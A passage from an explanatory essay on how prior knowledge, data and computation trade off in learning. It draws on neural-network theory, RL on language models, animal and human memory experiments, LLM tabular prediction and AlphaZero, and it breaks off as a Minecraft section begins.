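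A staircase helps only a learner that can build on what it has found. Kernel methods, an older family of learning programs, can't do this because they combine a fixed set of features. For a target whose largest product has four inputs, they need on the order of $d^4$ examples, whether or not the target also contains easier, lower-order terms.

### Trading examples for computation

Winston contrasted his arch program with one from the University of Illinois that did not need a teacher to put the examples in order. It took all the examples at once and searched a huge tree of possible descriptions, keeping a few of the best at each stage. Winston said its descriptions of soybean diseases were better than those in the plant pathology books. He thought learning from ordered examples suited people, who have little memory to work with, and the search suited computers.

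A search also works on task B. There are 41,417,124,750 ways to choose four inputs out of 1,000. A program built on the assumption that the answer is the product of four inputs can test every set against the examples. A wrong set gives the right answer on a random example half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 42 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is below 1%. A computer that tests a billion sets a second would finish in under a minute.

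This is close to the fewest examples that could be enough, since telling that many sets apart takes about 35 yes-or-no answers. With more examples, a program can do much less work. If we write an input of +1 as 0 and an input of −1 as 1, B depends on whether the relevant inputs add up to an even or an odd number. Each example then gives a linear equation with 1,000 unknowns, one for each input, showing whether that input is relevant. About 1,010 random examples almost always leave a single solution, and the elimination method that schools teach for simultaneous equations finds it in at most about a billion elementary steps.

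| Method for task B | What it takes for granted | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every set | The answer is a product of exactly four inputs | 42 | About 80 billion checks |
| Solve equations | The answer is a product of some of the inputs | 1,010 | At most about a billion steps |
| Train a network online | Neither of these | About a billion | About a trillion steps for each neuron |

The first two rows show that computation can replace data: the search does at least 80 times as much work but needs only 1/24 as many examples. This is well worth doing when each example is a patient or a crash test, and a faster computer makes it more so. It is the strongest support in learning theory for the advocates of speed.

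The network does worse on both counts because the programmers of the other two methods knew that the answer was a product of inputs and built that in. Those methods also rely on correct labels. A single wrong label would make either program discard the right answer, unless the programmer allowed for errors and supplied more examples.

The computation needed to save examples this way grows quickly with the number of relevant inputs. With ten relevant inputs instead of four, the search needs only about 85 examples, twice as many as before, but it has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets to try, which would take the same computer more than 8 million years. A computer a thousand times faster would still need more than 8,000 years. The elimination method solves this version with the same 1,010 examples and in the same time as before, because it doesn't depend on how many inputs are relevant. Recognizing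 that the task is a set of linear equations therefore saves far more time here than a thousandfold increase in speed.

### How far the leap result reaches

For inputs of +1 and −1, the general rule about leaps is still a conjecture. Earlier work showed that a network can learn a staircase like A in about d steps but cannot learn B that fast. Abbe and colleagues (2023) prove the $d^3$ figure for a product of four inputs only when the inputs are Gaussian, meaning drawn from a continuous bell curve. The proof also assumes a two-layer network trained one layer at a time, with limits on the size of its weights.

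For binary inputs they do have a lower limit, but it applies to a different kind of learner, any method that gets its information only as noisy averages of the label multiplied by some function of the inputs. The computation such a method needs grows at least as fast as $d^L$, which matches the conjecture if one counts the d calculations that a network makes for each neuron at each step. Ordinary training isn't exactly a method of this kind, since it handles examples one at a time.

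The theory also assumes that the inputs are independent of one another, which neighbouring pixels or words are not. It covers only "regular" networks, which start without any special wiring for the task. As Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain, earlier researchers showed that an engineer can wire a network so that ordinary training makes it imitate any efficient learning algorithm. Such a network could presumably learn B by something like the elimination method, but the engineer would have built in the missing prior concept.

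Online training is the most important of these restrictions, because in practice developers often show a network the same data several times. Abbe and colleagues (2023) conjectured that repeated passes would cut the number of examples for a leap of four from $d^3$ to $d^2$. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the saving can be much larger with a small change to online training, in which the program computes a trial step from each example and then uses the same example again to compute the real step. With Gaussian inputs, a network trained this way can find the relevant inputs of any polynomial target, including the four-way product, from about $d(\ln d)^2$ examples. For 1,000 inputs this is about 48,000 examples instead of a billion, again ignoring constant factors.

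The second look helps because it makes the weight update depend on more complicated functions of the label, including its square. The average value of the label $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ is the same whatever $z_1$ is, but its square, $z_1^2z_2^2z_3^2z_4^2$, tends to be larger when $z_1$ is far from zero in either direction. The same is true of the other three variables, so the network can find each of the four separately.

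With inputs of +1 and −1, the square of the label is always 1, so it carries no information about the function. No other transformation of the label helps either, because the label has only two values. Arnaboldi and colleagues list functions like B, known as sparse parities, among the exceptions that remain hard. The leap is therefore a poor general measure of a function's difficulty, because it measures difficulty for one training procedure. A slightly different procedure, with roughly twice the computation for each example, removes most of the difficulty for one large class of functions and none of it for another.

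### What a language model already finds likely

A pre-trained language model is far from a network with random weights. "Almost knowing" an answer can mean that the model gives it some probability, even if it would rarely produce it. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) work out how much harder learning becomes when that probability is low.

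In their framework, the learner can get answers only through a "sampling oracle". For each query, it submits a question and receives one answer drawn at random from the base model, along with D numbers that describe the answer (its features). A stronger version of the oracle also lets it draw answers from adjusted versions of the model. The learner can then ask a judge, such as a person or a proof-checking program, to score an answer. Foster and colleagues count the scores as the data the learner needs and the samples as its computation. The two can differ greatly. For example, a learner might draw a million answers and have only a hundred of them scored.

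They assume that training can adjust the model only in a simple way, which they call the linear-softmax form:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer y to question x, φ(x, y) is a list of features, and θ is a list of D weights that training can change. The model becomes more likely to give answers whose features have a high weighted sum. The learner tries to get a high average score after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets the size of that penalty. This formula describes a network in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues chose it as perhaps the simplest case, and they cite some evidence that the later training of deep models behaves similarly.

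If $\pi^*$ is the best model that training could reach under the penalty, the coverage coefficient is

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the best model would give a certain proof a probability of 1/2 and the base model gives it one in a million, then C is at least 500,000. C is roughly the number of answers the learner has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

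Suppose a theorem has only one proof, which takes 30 steps, and the base model gets each step right with probability p if the previous steps were right. The model then needs $(1/p)^{30}$ attempts on average to write the complete proof once, which is about a billion attempts if p is 0.5 and about 24 if p is 0.9. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.63 would save as much time as making the computer a thousand times faster. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 would be equivalent to making it about 45 million times faster.

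### Few scores, many samples

A learner with poor coverage may still need very little data. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, XPO, that deliberately tries out informative answers and needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{D^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

scores to come within ε of the best achievable result, with a chance δ of failure. C does not appear in this formula. The judge's scores have to pin down only D weights, and it doesn't matter for that purpose how unlikely the best answer was at the start. By contrast, a common training method that simply samples from its current model and learns from the scores can need about C of them, unless β is large enough to keep the number down.

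The difficulty with XPO is computation, since nobody has shown that a computer can carry out its training step in a reasonable time. The main theorem in the paper explains why no algorithm in this framework can escape the problem. Suppose that scores range from 0 to 1, that there are Y possible answers, and that an algorithm works on every problem of this form with a coverage coefficient of up to C. Then either it asks for at least Y/8 scores on some problem, or the number of samples it draws grows at least in proportion to

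$$\min\left\{ e^{\beta^2 D/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C \right\}$$

For written answers of any length, Y is so large that asking for Y/8 scores is out of the question.

The proof of the theorem uses a case with one good answer among many poor ones. The base model gives the good answer a low probability, and so does any adjusted model whose weights don't already point almost exactly at it. The learner can find it either by guessing weights until it hits on the right direction, which takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with D, or by drawing about C answers from the base model. Reasoning about the scores does not help, because until the good answer appears, the learner has seen nothing that sets it apart.

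The middle term in the formula limits the minimum number of samples that the theorem can guarantee are needed. When β is 0.05, the term is about 22,000, so the guaranteed minimum is at most of that order, even if C is in the millions. When β is 0.02, the limit is about 70 billion. For the 30-step proof, the theorem would guarantee a minimum of around a billion samples only if β were below about 0.024 and there were enough features to make guessing the weights hopeless. Small β is still the interesting case, because a large penalty stops the model from moving far from what it already does.

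Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to the limit. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model, but requests scores only for pairs whose features differ in a way it has not yet covered. The maximum number of such pairs depends on the number of features and the accuracy required, and drawing more samples does not raise it. The algorithm estimates the weights from these scores. It then produces answers by drawing from the base model and accepting or rejecting each one according to its predicted score. It uses further scores to correct the weights where they are still uncertain. The algorithm needs only a modest number of scores, but the number of samples it draws grows in proportion to C.

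Even after training, the learner may have to draw about C samples from the base model to give a single answer, because training taught it to recognise good answers without making them likely. Few users would notice if C were 24, but if C were a billion, the learner could hardly use the skill, even though it had in a sense acquired it.

In this framework, extra computation can replace missing prior knowledge, but it takes about C attempts. If a base model gives a good answer once in 10,000 attempts, a developer with enough chips can run that many. However, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps the model finds hard, so a proof of 60 steps, each with p = 0.5, would take about $10^{18}$ attempts.

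The theorem gives a worst case and applies only to learners that get their answers by sampling from the model. It does not cover a learner that could look up the proof or ask a mathematician for the first ten steps, and such a learner would be getting some of the missing knowledge from somewhere else.

A learner can also do better by working on one step at a time. Suppose that a checker in the 30-step example evaluates each step, and the model retries any step it gets wrong. At p = 0.5, each step takes two attempts on average, so the whole proof takes 60 single-step attempts instead of a billion complete ones. At p = 0.9, it takes 33 single-step attempts, which require much less computation than the 24 complete attempts needed without step-by-step checking. The better base model's advantage shrinks from a factor of 45 million, when the checker evaluates only finished proofs, to less than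 two.

Like the lower terms of a staircase, the checker's verdicts let the learner find the parts of a skill separately. Foster and colleagues prove a related result for models that write one token at a time. If the best model can be written in that form, with the same kind of linear adjustment, exploring token by token replaces the coverage coefficient of the whole answer with that of a single token, which is usually far smaller. In practice, feedback on single steps can be hard to get. A proof-checking program can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem.

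## Experiments with animals and people

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in which monkeys practised on 344 small problems that had little in common except the way to solve them. In each problem, a monkey saw two objects, one of which hid a piece of food. It picked one, looked underneath, and then chose again several times. The food was always under the same object, but that object wasn't always on the same side. The next problem used two new objects. Medin (1972) calls this the first experiment designed specifically to study how monkeys transfer learning from one problem to another.

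On the early problems, the monkeys improved slowly over many trials. By the end, they chose correctly on the second trial of a new problem more than nine times out of ten. No monkey can beat chance on the first trial, which, as Medin points out, only provides information. That trial shows which object hides the food, so the experienced monkeys were learning almost as fast as the counting limit allows.

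The inexperienced monkeys got the same information from their first trial but couldn't make much use of it. They were presumably also open to other rules, such as "choose the left side" or "choose whichever object I didn't choose last time". With practice, they learned to attend to the object, stay with it if it hid food and switch if it didn't. As in Baxter's theory of learning from many related tasks, the monkeys needed hardly any experience with the last problem because they had already practised on earlier ones for thousands of trials.

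Age also affected how well monkeys learned. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) compared groups of monkeys from 60 to 360 days old. The ability to learn a first problem increased until about 150 days and then levelled off. But every group fell short of adult monkeys at improving from one problem to the next, and the youngest barely improved. The most likely reason is that the young monkeys' brains were still developing, though the adults also had more experience.

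### Rats with a map

In 2007, neuroscientists in Edinburgh and their colleagues reported that rats could learn a new fact in one trial if it fitted what they already knew. The rats searched for food in an arena 1.6 metres square with six sand-filled wells, each matched to one flavour, such as banana or bacon. In each trial, a rat tasted one flavour in a box at the side, then had to find the well where the experimenters had buried more of the same food. Each session had one trial per flavour, and sessions were two days apart. The rats needed about ten sessions, or ten trials per flavour, before they did reliably better than chance.

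After 20 sessions, the experimenters replaced two of the flavours and their wells with new flavours in new wells nearby. Each rat found food once at each new well. The next day, with no food in the arena, the rats tasted one of the new flavours and dug mostly in the right place.

The rats might have done this just because they were used to the arena and the task. To test this, the experimenters trained nine other rats in two rooms. In one room, each flavour stayed in the same well, while in the other, the experimenters rearranged the same flavours among the same wells every two sessions. They then gave the rats one trial with each of two new pairs. A day later, the rats remembered the new pairs from the stable room but not those from the changeable one. They headed for the wells equally fast in both rooms, so they don't seem to have been less motivated in the second. They may, however, have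 learned that pairings in the second room don't last and aren't worth remembering, which would also be prior knowledge, but of a different kind from a map.

The rats' knowledge was much less general than that of Harlow's monkeys, whose rule worked for any two objects. When experienced rats moved to a different room, with six new flavours in a new arrangement, they learned no faster than they had the first time.

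The experiment also showed that prior knowledge isn't always enough. The experimenters destroyed the hippocampus, a brain structure that helps form new memories, in some of the rats that had learned the map. These rats still remembered the original pairs, and even the two pairs they had met only once, two days before the operation. But they couldn't learn any more pairs, even though their map was intact.

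Rats that had the operation 3 hours after learning two new pairs forgot them, while rats that had it 48 hours after learning them still remembered them. Many neuroscientists had thought that a memory takes weeks to become independent of the hippocampus. With a map in place, it took two days at most, though building the map had taken about a month. In these rats, prior knowledge reduced both the number of trials needed to learn new pairs and the time the brain needed to store them.

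### How knowledge enlarges memory

*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) recounts that a chess master who looks at a position for 5 seconds can put nearly all of its 32 pieces back in place, while a novice remembers where three or four were. The obvious explanation is that masters have better memories.

The psychologist Michelene Chi tested this in 1978 with six children who knew more about chess than six adults did. The children, about 10 years old on average, played in tournaments, while the adults had played as children but had not kept it up. Chi (1990) reports in *Memory development* that the children remembered 9.3 chess pieces and the adults 5.9. The children didn't have better memories in general, because when Chi read out digits instead, they remembered 6.1 and the adults 7.8, which is normal for each age group.

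Chi's explanation is that short-term memory has a limited number of slots, but what fits in a slot depends on what a person knows. A five-year-old may need two slots for a 9 and a 6, while an adult stores the number 96 in one. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* gives the example of 31415926535, which takes up one slot for anyone who recognises the digits of pi. Even the adults' advantage with digits might come partly from knowing more about numbers.

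The study was small. Schneider (1993) gives the group sizes and describes the comparison as a way to separate knowledge from age. The comparison separates knowledge from talent less well, because children who enter tournaments may have had an unusually good memory for chess positions before they knew much chess.

Chi also describes a five-year-old who recalled classmates' names by going round the classroom seat by seat. The child could state every classmate's age, sex and school grade but didn't use these facts to recall the names. Chi argues that the child's memory was organised by seating, so the other facts weren't stored in a way that helped with this task. A tester might instead have concluded that the child lacked the skill to apply them. A learner can evidently pass a test of prior knowledge without having that knowledge in a form that helps with a new skill.

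### The runner who remembered 80 digits

Chase and Ericsson studied how a person with an ordinary memory could develop an exceptional one. They paid a student, whom they call SF, by the hour to listen to random digits at one per second and repeat them in order. Each sequence was one digit longer than the last if he had got the last one right, and one digit shorter if he hadn't. After more than 230 hours of practice, SF's span had grown from 7 digits to 79. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon first reported this result in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980).

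On the fourth day, SF said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to hear groups of digits as running times. The sequence 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for a mile. He later learned to code groups that couldn't be times in other ways, such as ages, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6. Another volunteer did about as well as SF for the first four days, but never found a code like this and made little further progress. He was also less motivated and gave up after a couple of weeks.

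Chase and Ericsson then tested whether SF's memory depended on running times. They gave him sequences that he couldn't turn into running times, and his average span fell from about 16 digits to 12.7. It might have fallen further if he hadn't found ways to convert some of the digits, such as remembering 564 as a mile in 6:04 and also remembering that he had converted it. A few days later they gave him sequences made up entirely of running times, and his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

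SF's short-term memory doesn't seem to have grown. He never put more than five digits into one group and almost never kept more than three or four groups in order without arranging them into larger clusters. Four groups of four digits make only 16, so he needed a hierarchy to reach 80. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before repeating the digits, he lost little except the last group, because the other digits were already in long-term memory, attached to what he knew about races. After three months of practice, he could still remember only about six random consonants, since he had no code for them.

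SF therefore built his better memory for digits out of prior concepts. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* concludes that with a suitable system "there is seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". One student is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but in an experiment that psychologists reported in 1987, two other people also reached spans of 80 and 90 digits. The second person took 86 sessions, with digits chosen to match historical facts that person knew. The psychologists found that only getting faster at encoding and retrieving the digits needed extensive practice. SF had spent some of his two years inventing his system.

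None of this makes memory capacity unimportant. David Hambrick and Randall Engle studied it together with knowledge in 2002. They measured what adults knew about baseball and how much working memory they had, meaning how well they could hold information in mind while using it. The participants then listened to radio commentary on fictional baseball games and answered questions about it. If K is a person's knowledge, M is their working memory and S is their score, a simple model of such an experiment is

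$$S = a + bK + cM + dKM$$

where a, b, c and d are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. An extra unit of working memory adds c + dK to the score. If d is negative, working memory matters less to people who know more, so knowledge makes up for a poor memory. If d is positive, a good memory helps knowledgeable people most.

In Hahn and Kellogg (2018), knowledge and working memory both improved recall. People who knew a lot about baseball benefited more from a large working memory than people who knew little, which suggests a positive d. Chi's slots would explain this. If there are M slots and each holds an amount K, the total is M times K, so an extra slot adds K, which is larger for an expert.

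Hahn and Kellogg also describe different results in other fields. Pilots relied less on working memory as they learned more about aviation, and geologists with good spatial ability were better at mapping bedrock only if they knew little geology. Experts in these fields may see the answer without holding much in mind, whereas someone following a baseball commentary has to remember the events, however well they know the rules. *Limits on the Predictive Power of Domain-Specific Experience and Knowledge* reports that working memory predicts how well people do complex tasks even when they have a lot of experience and knowledge. These findings are mostly correlations, though, and people with good memories may have learned more about baseball or aviation in the first place.

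### A video game with the familiar things removed

An adult's prior knowledge is hard to remove, so Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) made it useless in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. Then they redrew the game without changing its layout or rules. In one version, plain blocks of colour replaced the pictures, so players could not recognise the key. In others, it was hard to tell which parts of the screen were objects, or ladders no longer looked climbable, or ladders no longer looked alike.

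People finished the original game in about 2 minutes, but they needed more than 20 when enough of the familiar cues were removed. The most useful prior concepts were very general, especially the ideas that a screen contains separate objects worth investigating and that things that look the same behave the same. Knowing what a key is for mattered less, perhaps because a player who sees an isolated object will usually touch it anyway.

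A reinforcement-learning agent needed around 4 million actions to learn the original game. Most of the redrawn versions were no harder for it, because it had no concept of a key or a ladder to begin with. It did learn more slowly when identical things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its neural network, which processes a patch of the picture in the same way wherever it appears. This design builds in one of the concepts that people use, that identical things look alike.

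At 30 actions a second, 20 minutes is 36,000 actions, so even the struggling players needed only about a hundredth of the agent's experience. They still understood that they were playing a game, that the arrow keys moved a character, and that a sudden return to the start meant they had made a mistake. They may also have been better than the agent at reasoning about what they saw. The experiment can't separate these advantages. It may also overstate how much missing knowledge slows learning, because a strange picture can also confuse or bore people.

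### Do students who know more learn faster?

Studies of students give much weaker support than these experiments do for the idea that more prior knowledge always means faster learning. *Domain-Specific Prior Knowledge and Learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2022) combined 8,776 results from research that tested people's knowledge of a subject before and after they studied it. The average correlation between the two scores was 0.53, so people who started ahead tended to finish ahead. But the correlation between the first score and how much people *improved* was −0.06, which is practically zero.

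Much depends on how one measures improvement. Here are two invented students:

| | First test | Second test | Points gained | Share of possible gain | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 60% | 40 | 50% | 6 times as high |
| Ben | 80% | 96% | 16 | 80% | 6 times as high |

Ann learned more if we count points, and Ben learned more if we count the share of missing knowledge each acquired. If we count odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), they learned the same amount.

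Points are a poor measure because a test has a ceiling. Ben could gain 20 points at most, even if he learned far more than the test covered. Luck adds to the problem. Someone who guesses well on the first test gets a high score and will probably guess less well the second time, so a high first score tends to come before a small gain even if knowledge has no effect on learning. If both sets of scores have the same spread and their correlation is r, the correlation between first score and points gained is

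$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

With r at 0.53, this comes to −0.48. By this measure, knowing more at the start would look like a serious handicap.

Simonsmeier and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by using the normalized gain, which is the share of the possible gain that a student achieves. This measure corrects for students near the top having fewer points left to gain, but it exaggerates small drops in their scores. A drop from 95% to 90% is a normalized gain of −100%, while a drop from 20% to 15% is only −6%. This tends to lower the correlation, so the true relation between knowledge and learning could be somewhat more positive than −0.06, though it is hard to say by how much.

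The correlation also varies widely around the average. The researchers estimate that in a new study it could lie almost anywhere between −0.69 and 0.62. Prior knowledge seems to help a lot in some settings and do harm in others, for example when a student has a firm misconception or a lesson repeats what the better students already know. Simonsmeier and colleagues conclude that the data refute both "knowledge is power" and the claim that prior knowledge hardly matters, as general rules. They call for experiments on how much knowledge is enough to be useful. If a lesson requires fractions, a student who knows none could learn nothing from it, while one who knows some could learn and would gain little from knowing more. A single correlation across all the students would largely fail to show this threshold.

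### The same rate from different starting points

In *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) tracked learning from one practice question to the next, using 1.3 million observations from 27 datasets. Students from elementary school to college practised mathematics, science or languages online, with software that helped them when they made mistakes. The researchers divided each course into small skills and estimated how often each student was right at the start and how much that improved with each practice opportunity.

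Students in the same course began at different levels. Those in the lower half got about 55% of answers right, and those in the upper half about 75%. But they improved at remarkably similar rates. With each opportunity to practice, the logarithm of a typical student's odds of being right rose by about 0.1, so the odds rose by about 11%. That is a gain of about 2.5 percentage points for a student at 55% and 1.9 for a student at 75%.

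Even with identical rates, prior knowledge makes a large difference to how soon a student acquires a skill. If n is the number of opportunities that a student needs to get from an accuracy of p to an accuracy of q, then

$$n = 10\,\ln\!\left(\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}\right)$$

A student who starts at 75% needs about 3 opportunities to reach 80%, and one who starts at 55% needs about 12. The first student therefore has four times the sample efficiency, although both improve at the same rate per opportunity. Someone looking at these data could conclude that both students learn at the same speed or that the first learns four times as fast, depending on which measure they use.

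The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge speeds up its own growth. If that idea were right, students who started ahead should have pulled further ahead with every question. Some of the uniformity may come from the statistical model, because models of this kind move uncertain estimates for individual students towards the average. The result also depends on the choice of scale, as it did for Ann and Ben.

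Another reason is that the course designers had already broken the material into small component skills and arranged for help with each mistake, so most students probably had what they needed for the next step. In the terms of the staircase theory, every leap was small. Harlow's inexperienced monkeys and the rats in an unfamiliar room had no such preparation, and they learned slowly. We can therefore conclude little from equal rates among students who are ready for a course about how quickly unprepared students would learn. To find out, researchers would have to control what each learner knows before the lesson begins, which they can do with rats but rarely with students.

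## Experiments with neural networks given or denied prior knowledge

With neural networks, researchers can give one copy some knowledge, withhold it from an identical copy, and then teach both from the same examples.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, used the names of table columns to give or deny language models prior knowledge. They asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to predict a missing number in a new row for 20 scientific tables, from fields such as structural engineering and dental anatomy. In one version the models saw the columns' real names, and in another they saw the same numbers without names. The models' weights stayed fixed, so they could learn about a table only in context.

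The researchers scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse than that. These are typical scores, alongside those of the three best conventional prediction programs:

| Examples | Language models, with names | Language models, without names | Conventional programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | −13.4 | none |
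| 5 | 0.35 | about 0 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.87 | about 0.83 | 0.85 |

Names alone were not enough, because they suggest the direction of a relation but not its exact size. Adding names to five examples made a large difference. With 100 examples the difference had nearly gone, because the models could learn most of what the names suggested from the numbers. With 50 examples and names, the models scored 0.85, slightly more than with 100 examples and no names, so at that accuracy good names at least halved the data needed.

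When Ma and colleagues shuffled the column names within a table, the gain from having names fell from 0.34 to 0.05 at five examples. Names from an unrelated field made the predictions slightly worse. Letting the models reason longer before answering didn't substantially improve the predictions, though the researchers tried only one modest reasoning budget. The models did about as well on six tables published after their training data ended, so memorisation doesn't explain the results.

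### When the names are wrong

A second experiment compared the influence of the inputs' names with that of the examples. Under the same load, a beam twice as deep bends an eighth as much, while one twice as wide bends half as much. The researchers showed the models examples in which depth and width were equal, so the models could not tell from the numbers which input was which. They then asked about beams with unequal sides and scored each prediction from +1, if it followed the true formula, to −1, if it followed the formula with depth and width swapped.

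Across 25 formulas of this kind, the typical score was between 0.61 and 0.98, depending on the type of formula. When the researchers swapped the two names, the typical score turned negative, and without names it was 0. The models therefore inferred each input's role from the names alone.

For 12 of the formulas, the researchers then replaced some or all of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. With five contrary examples, the score moved to −0.86 without names, but with names it fell only from 0.89 to −0.24. With 20 contrary examples, the influence of the names approached zero.

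In four of the five models, this shift closely matched what probability theory recommends. If the learner's initial odds in favour of the names are O to 1, and each contrary example is L times as likely under the rival rule, the odds become even after

$$k = \frac{\ln O}{\ln L}$$

examples. Suppose L is 3. A learner that starts at 100 to 1 needs 5 contrary examples to change its mind, and one that starts at a million to 1 needs 13. A wrong prior concept therefore costs extra examples, but not a ruinous number, unless the learner is almost certain of it. With one formula, for the strength of soil, predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

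The models also differed greatly in how much they relied on names. Gemini 3 Flash relied on them most and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly at all. When the names were right and the examples were not enough to determine the answer, Gemini's predictions were off by 17% and DeepSeek's by 46%. A scientist with surprising data might still prefer DeepSeek, because a model that relies heavily on names will discount a real discovery.

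### A network that had never read a word

Those five models learned what a beam is from an enormous amount of text. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) gave a network much vaguer prior knowledge. They trained it to predict 150 billion bytes of synthetic data that contained no text, then tested whether it could learn real languages in context.

Each training sequence came from a small random program containing 8 to 32 numbers, which changed from step to step according to randomly chosen rules and a little noise. The program turned eight of these numbers into zeros and ones and combined them into one byte. Some numbers changed only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which made later parts of a sequence depend on much earlier ones, as they do in text. The researchers never used the same program twice, so the network could not improve by memorising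 sequences, only by getting better at working out an unfamiliar pattern from what it had seen so far.

They then gave the network Wikipedia articles in six languages, without changing its weights. A predictor that treats every byte as equally likely needs 8 bits to encode each one. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 words of English, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. The figures for different languages are hard to compare, because a Hindi or Chinese character takes up three bytes and an English letter takes one.

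It also learned to count from a list of numbers, though it needed to get further before it could carry. After 8,192 examples, it identified the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time if one was half the other, but only 68% of the time if they differed by a fifteenth. Its sums were approximate in the same way. It predicted the binary digits of pi no better than chance, even though a short program can produce them.

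On English and the other languages, the network's predictions were worse than those of ordinary language models, which train on trillions of tokens. The language test measured only prediction, so it doesn't show that the network could answer a question about what it had read. On six other kinds of data, including computer code, DNA and speech, the network needed 2.5% to 15% fewer bits than the best of three older compression methods. Those methods start with no training and mostly count repetitions, so simple counting accounts for much of what the network learned from these data.

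The random programs did carry a little information about real language, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the programs' settings partly by checking which ones led to good predictions of real text. Picking the best of 1,000 settings would convey at most 10 bits, though those bits might be valuable.

They think something similar explains why a child becomes fluent after tens of millions of words, while a language model trains on about a million times as many. In their view, evolution has given the child expectations about what a language can be like. The experiment makes this more plausible by showing that a network can learn something about any of six languages from a prior that contains none of them. But children also see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak, and the network had neither advantage.

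Developers can also supply prior concepts by teaching prerequisites first. Mayee Chen and colleagues tested this in *Skill-It!* (2023), using a method that estimates which skills help a language model learn others and adjusts the mix of training examples accordingly. On a collection of language tasks, the method reduced the error on a target skill by 13.6% compared with training on that skill alone. But in *Aioli* (2024), Chen and other colleagues compared several methods of choosing a training mix, including Skill-It, and found that none consistently did better than drawing equally from every group of data. Prerequisites may well matter, but they are hard to identify automatically without a lot of computation.

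### Go and chess from the rules alone

Board games provide the best evidence that a learner can learn without human concepts. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first studied 30 million moves by expert players, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, studied no expert moves and learned by playing against itself, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

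AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a position as input, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations. This search usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. After the game, the training program adjusts the network to match the search and the actual result more closely, which improves later searches. The network's weights start out random, so the first games are random too.

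After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. Four hours is a short time, but AlphaZero was playing on 5,000 specialised chips at once and, if it played at a steady rate, had finished about 19 million games by then. A person playing ten games a day would need more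 than 5,000 years to play as many.

AlphaZero could play so many games because the rules of chess make a perfect simulator that takes very little computation to run. A mind with unlimited speed could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone, without playing any games. AlphaZero's games were a way of computing what the rules imply, rather than evidence about an unknown world, such as a patient's symptoms or a falling apple. The lower limits on the number of examples therefore didn't apply, and in a task like this computing speed can make up for a lack of prior concepts.

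The reward also helped, because every game of Go has a winner. A random player that plays against itself wins half the time, so the training program had successes to reinforce from the first game. As the network improved, so did its opponent, and the next improvement was always close to what the network could already do.

Once AlphaZero had learned chess, its knowledge made up for a slower search. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, yet lost none of their 100 games. These counts somewhat overstate AlphaZero's efficiency, because it did far more arithmetic per position and ran on different hardware, but it still played well while examining far fewer positions. Search also mattered. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its network's first choice without searching and 5,185 when it searched. This gap implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of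 the version that searched.

### Minecraft with and without human video

In the video game Minecraft, a player who acts at random has almost no chance of finding a diamond, because the player must first cut wood, make a series of tools, and dig for stone and iron. Two well-known systems solved this problem in different ways.

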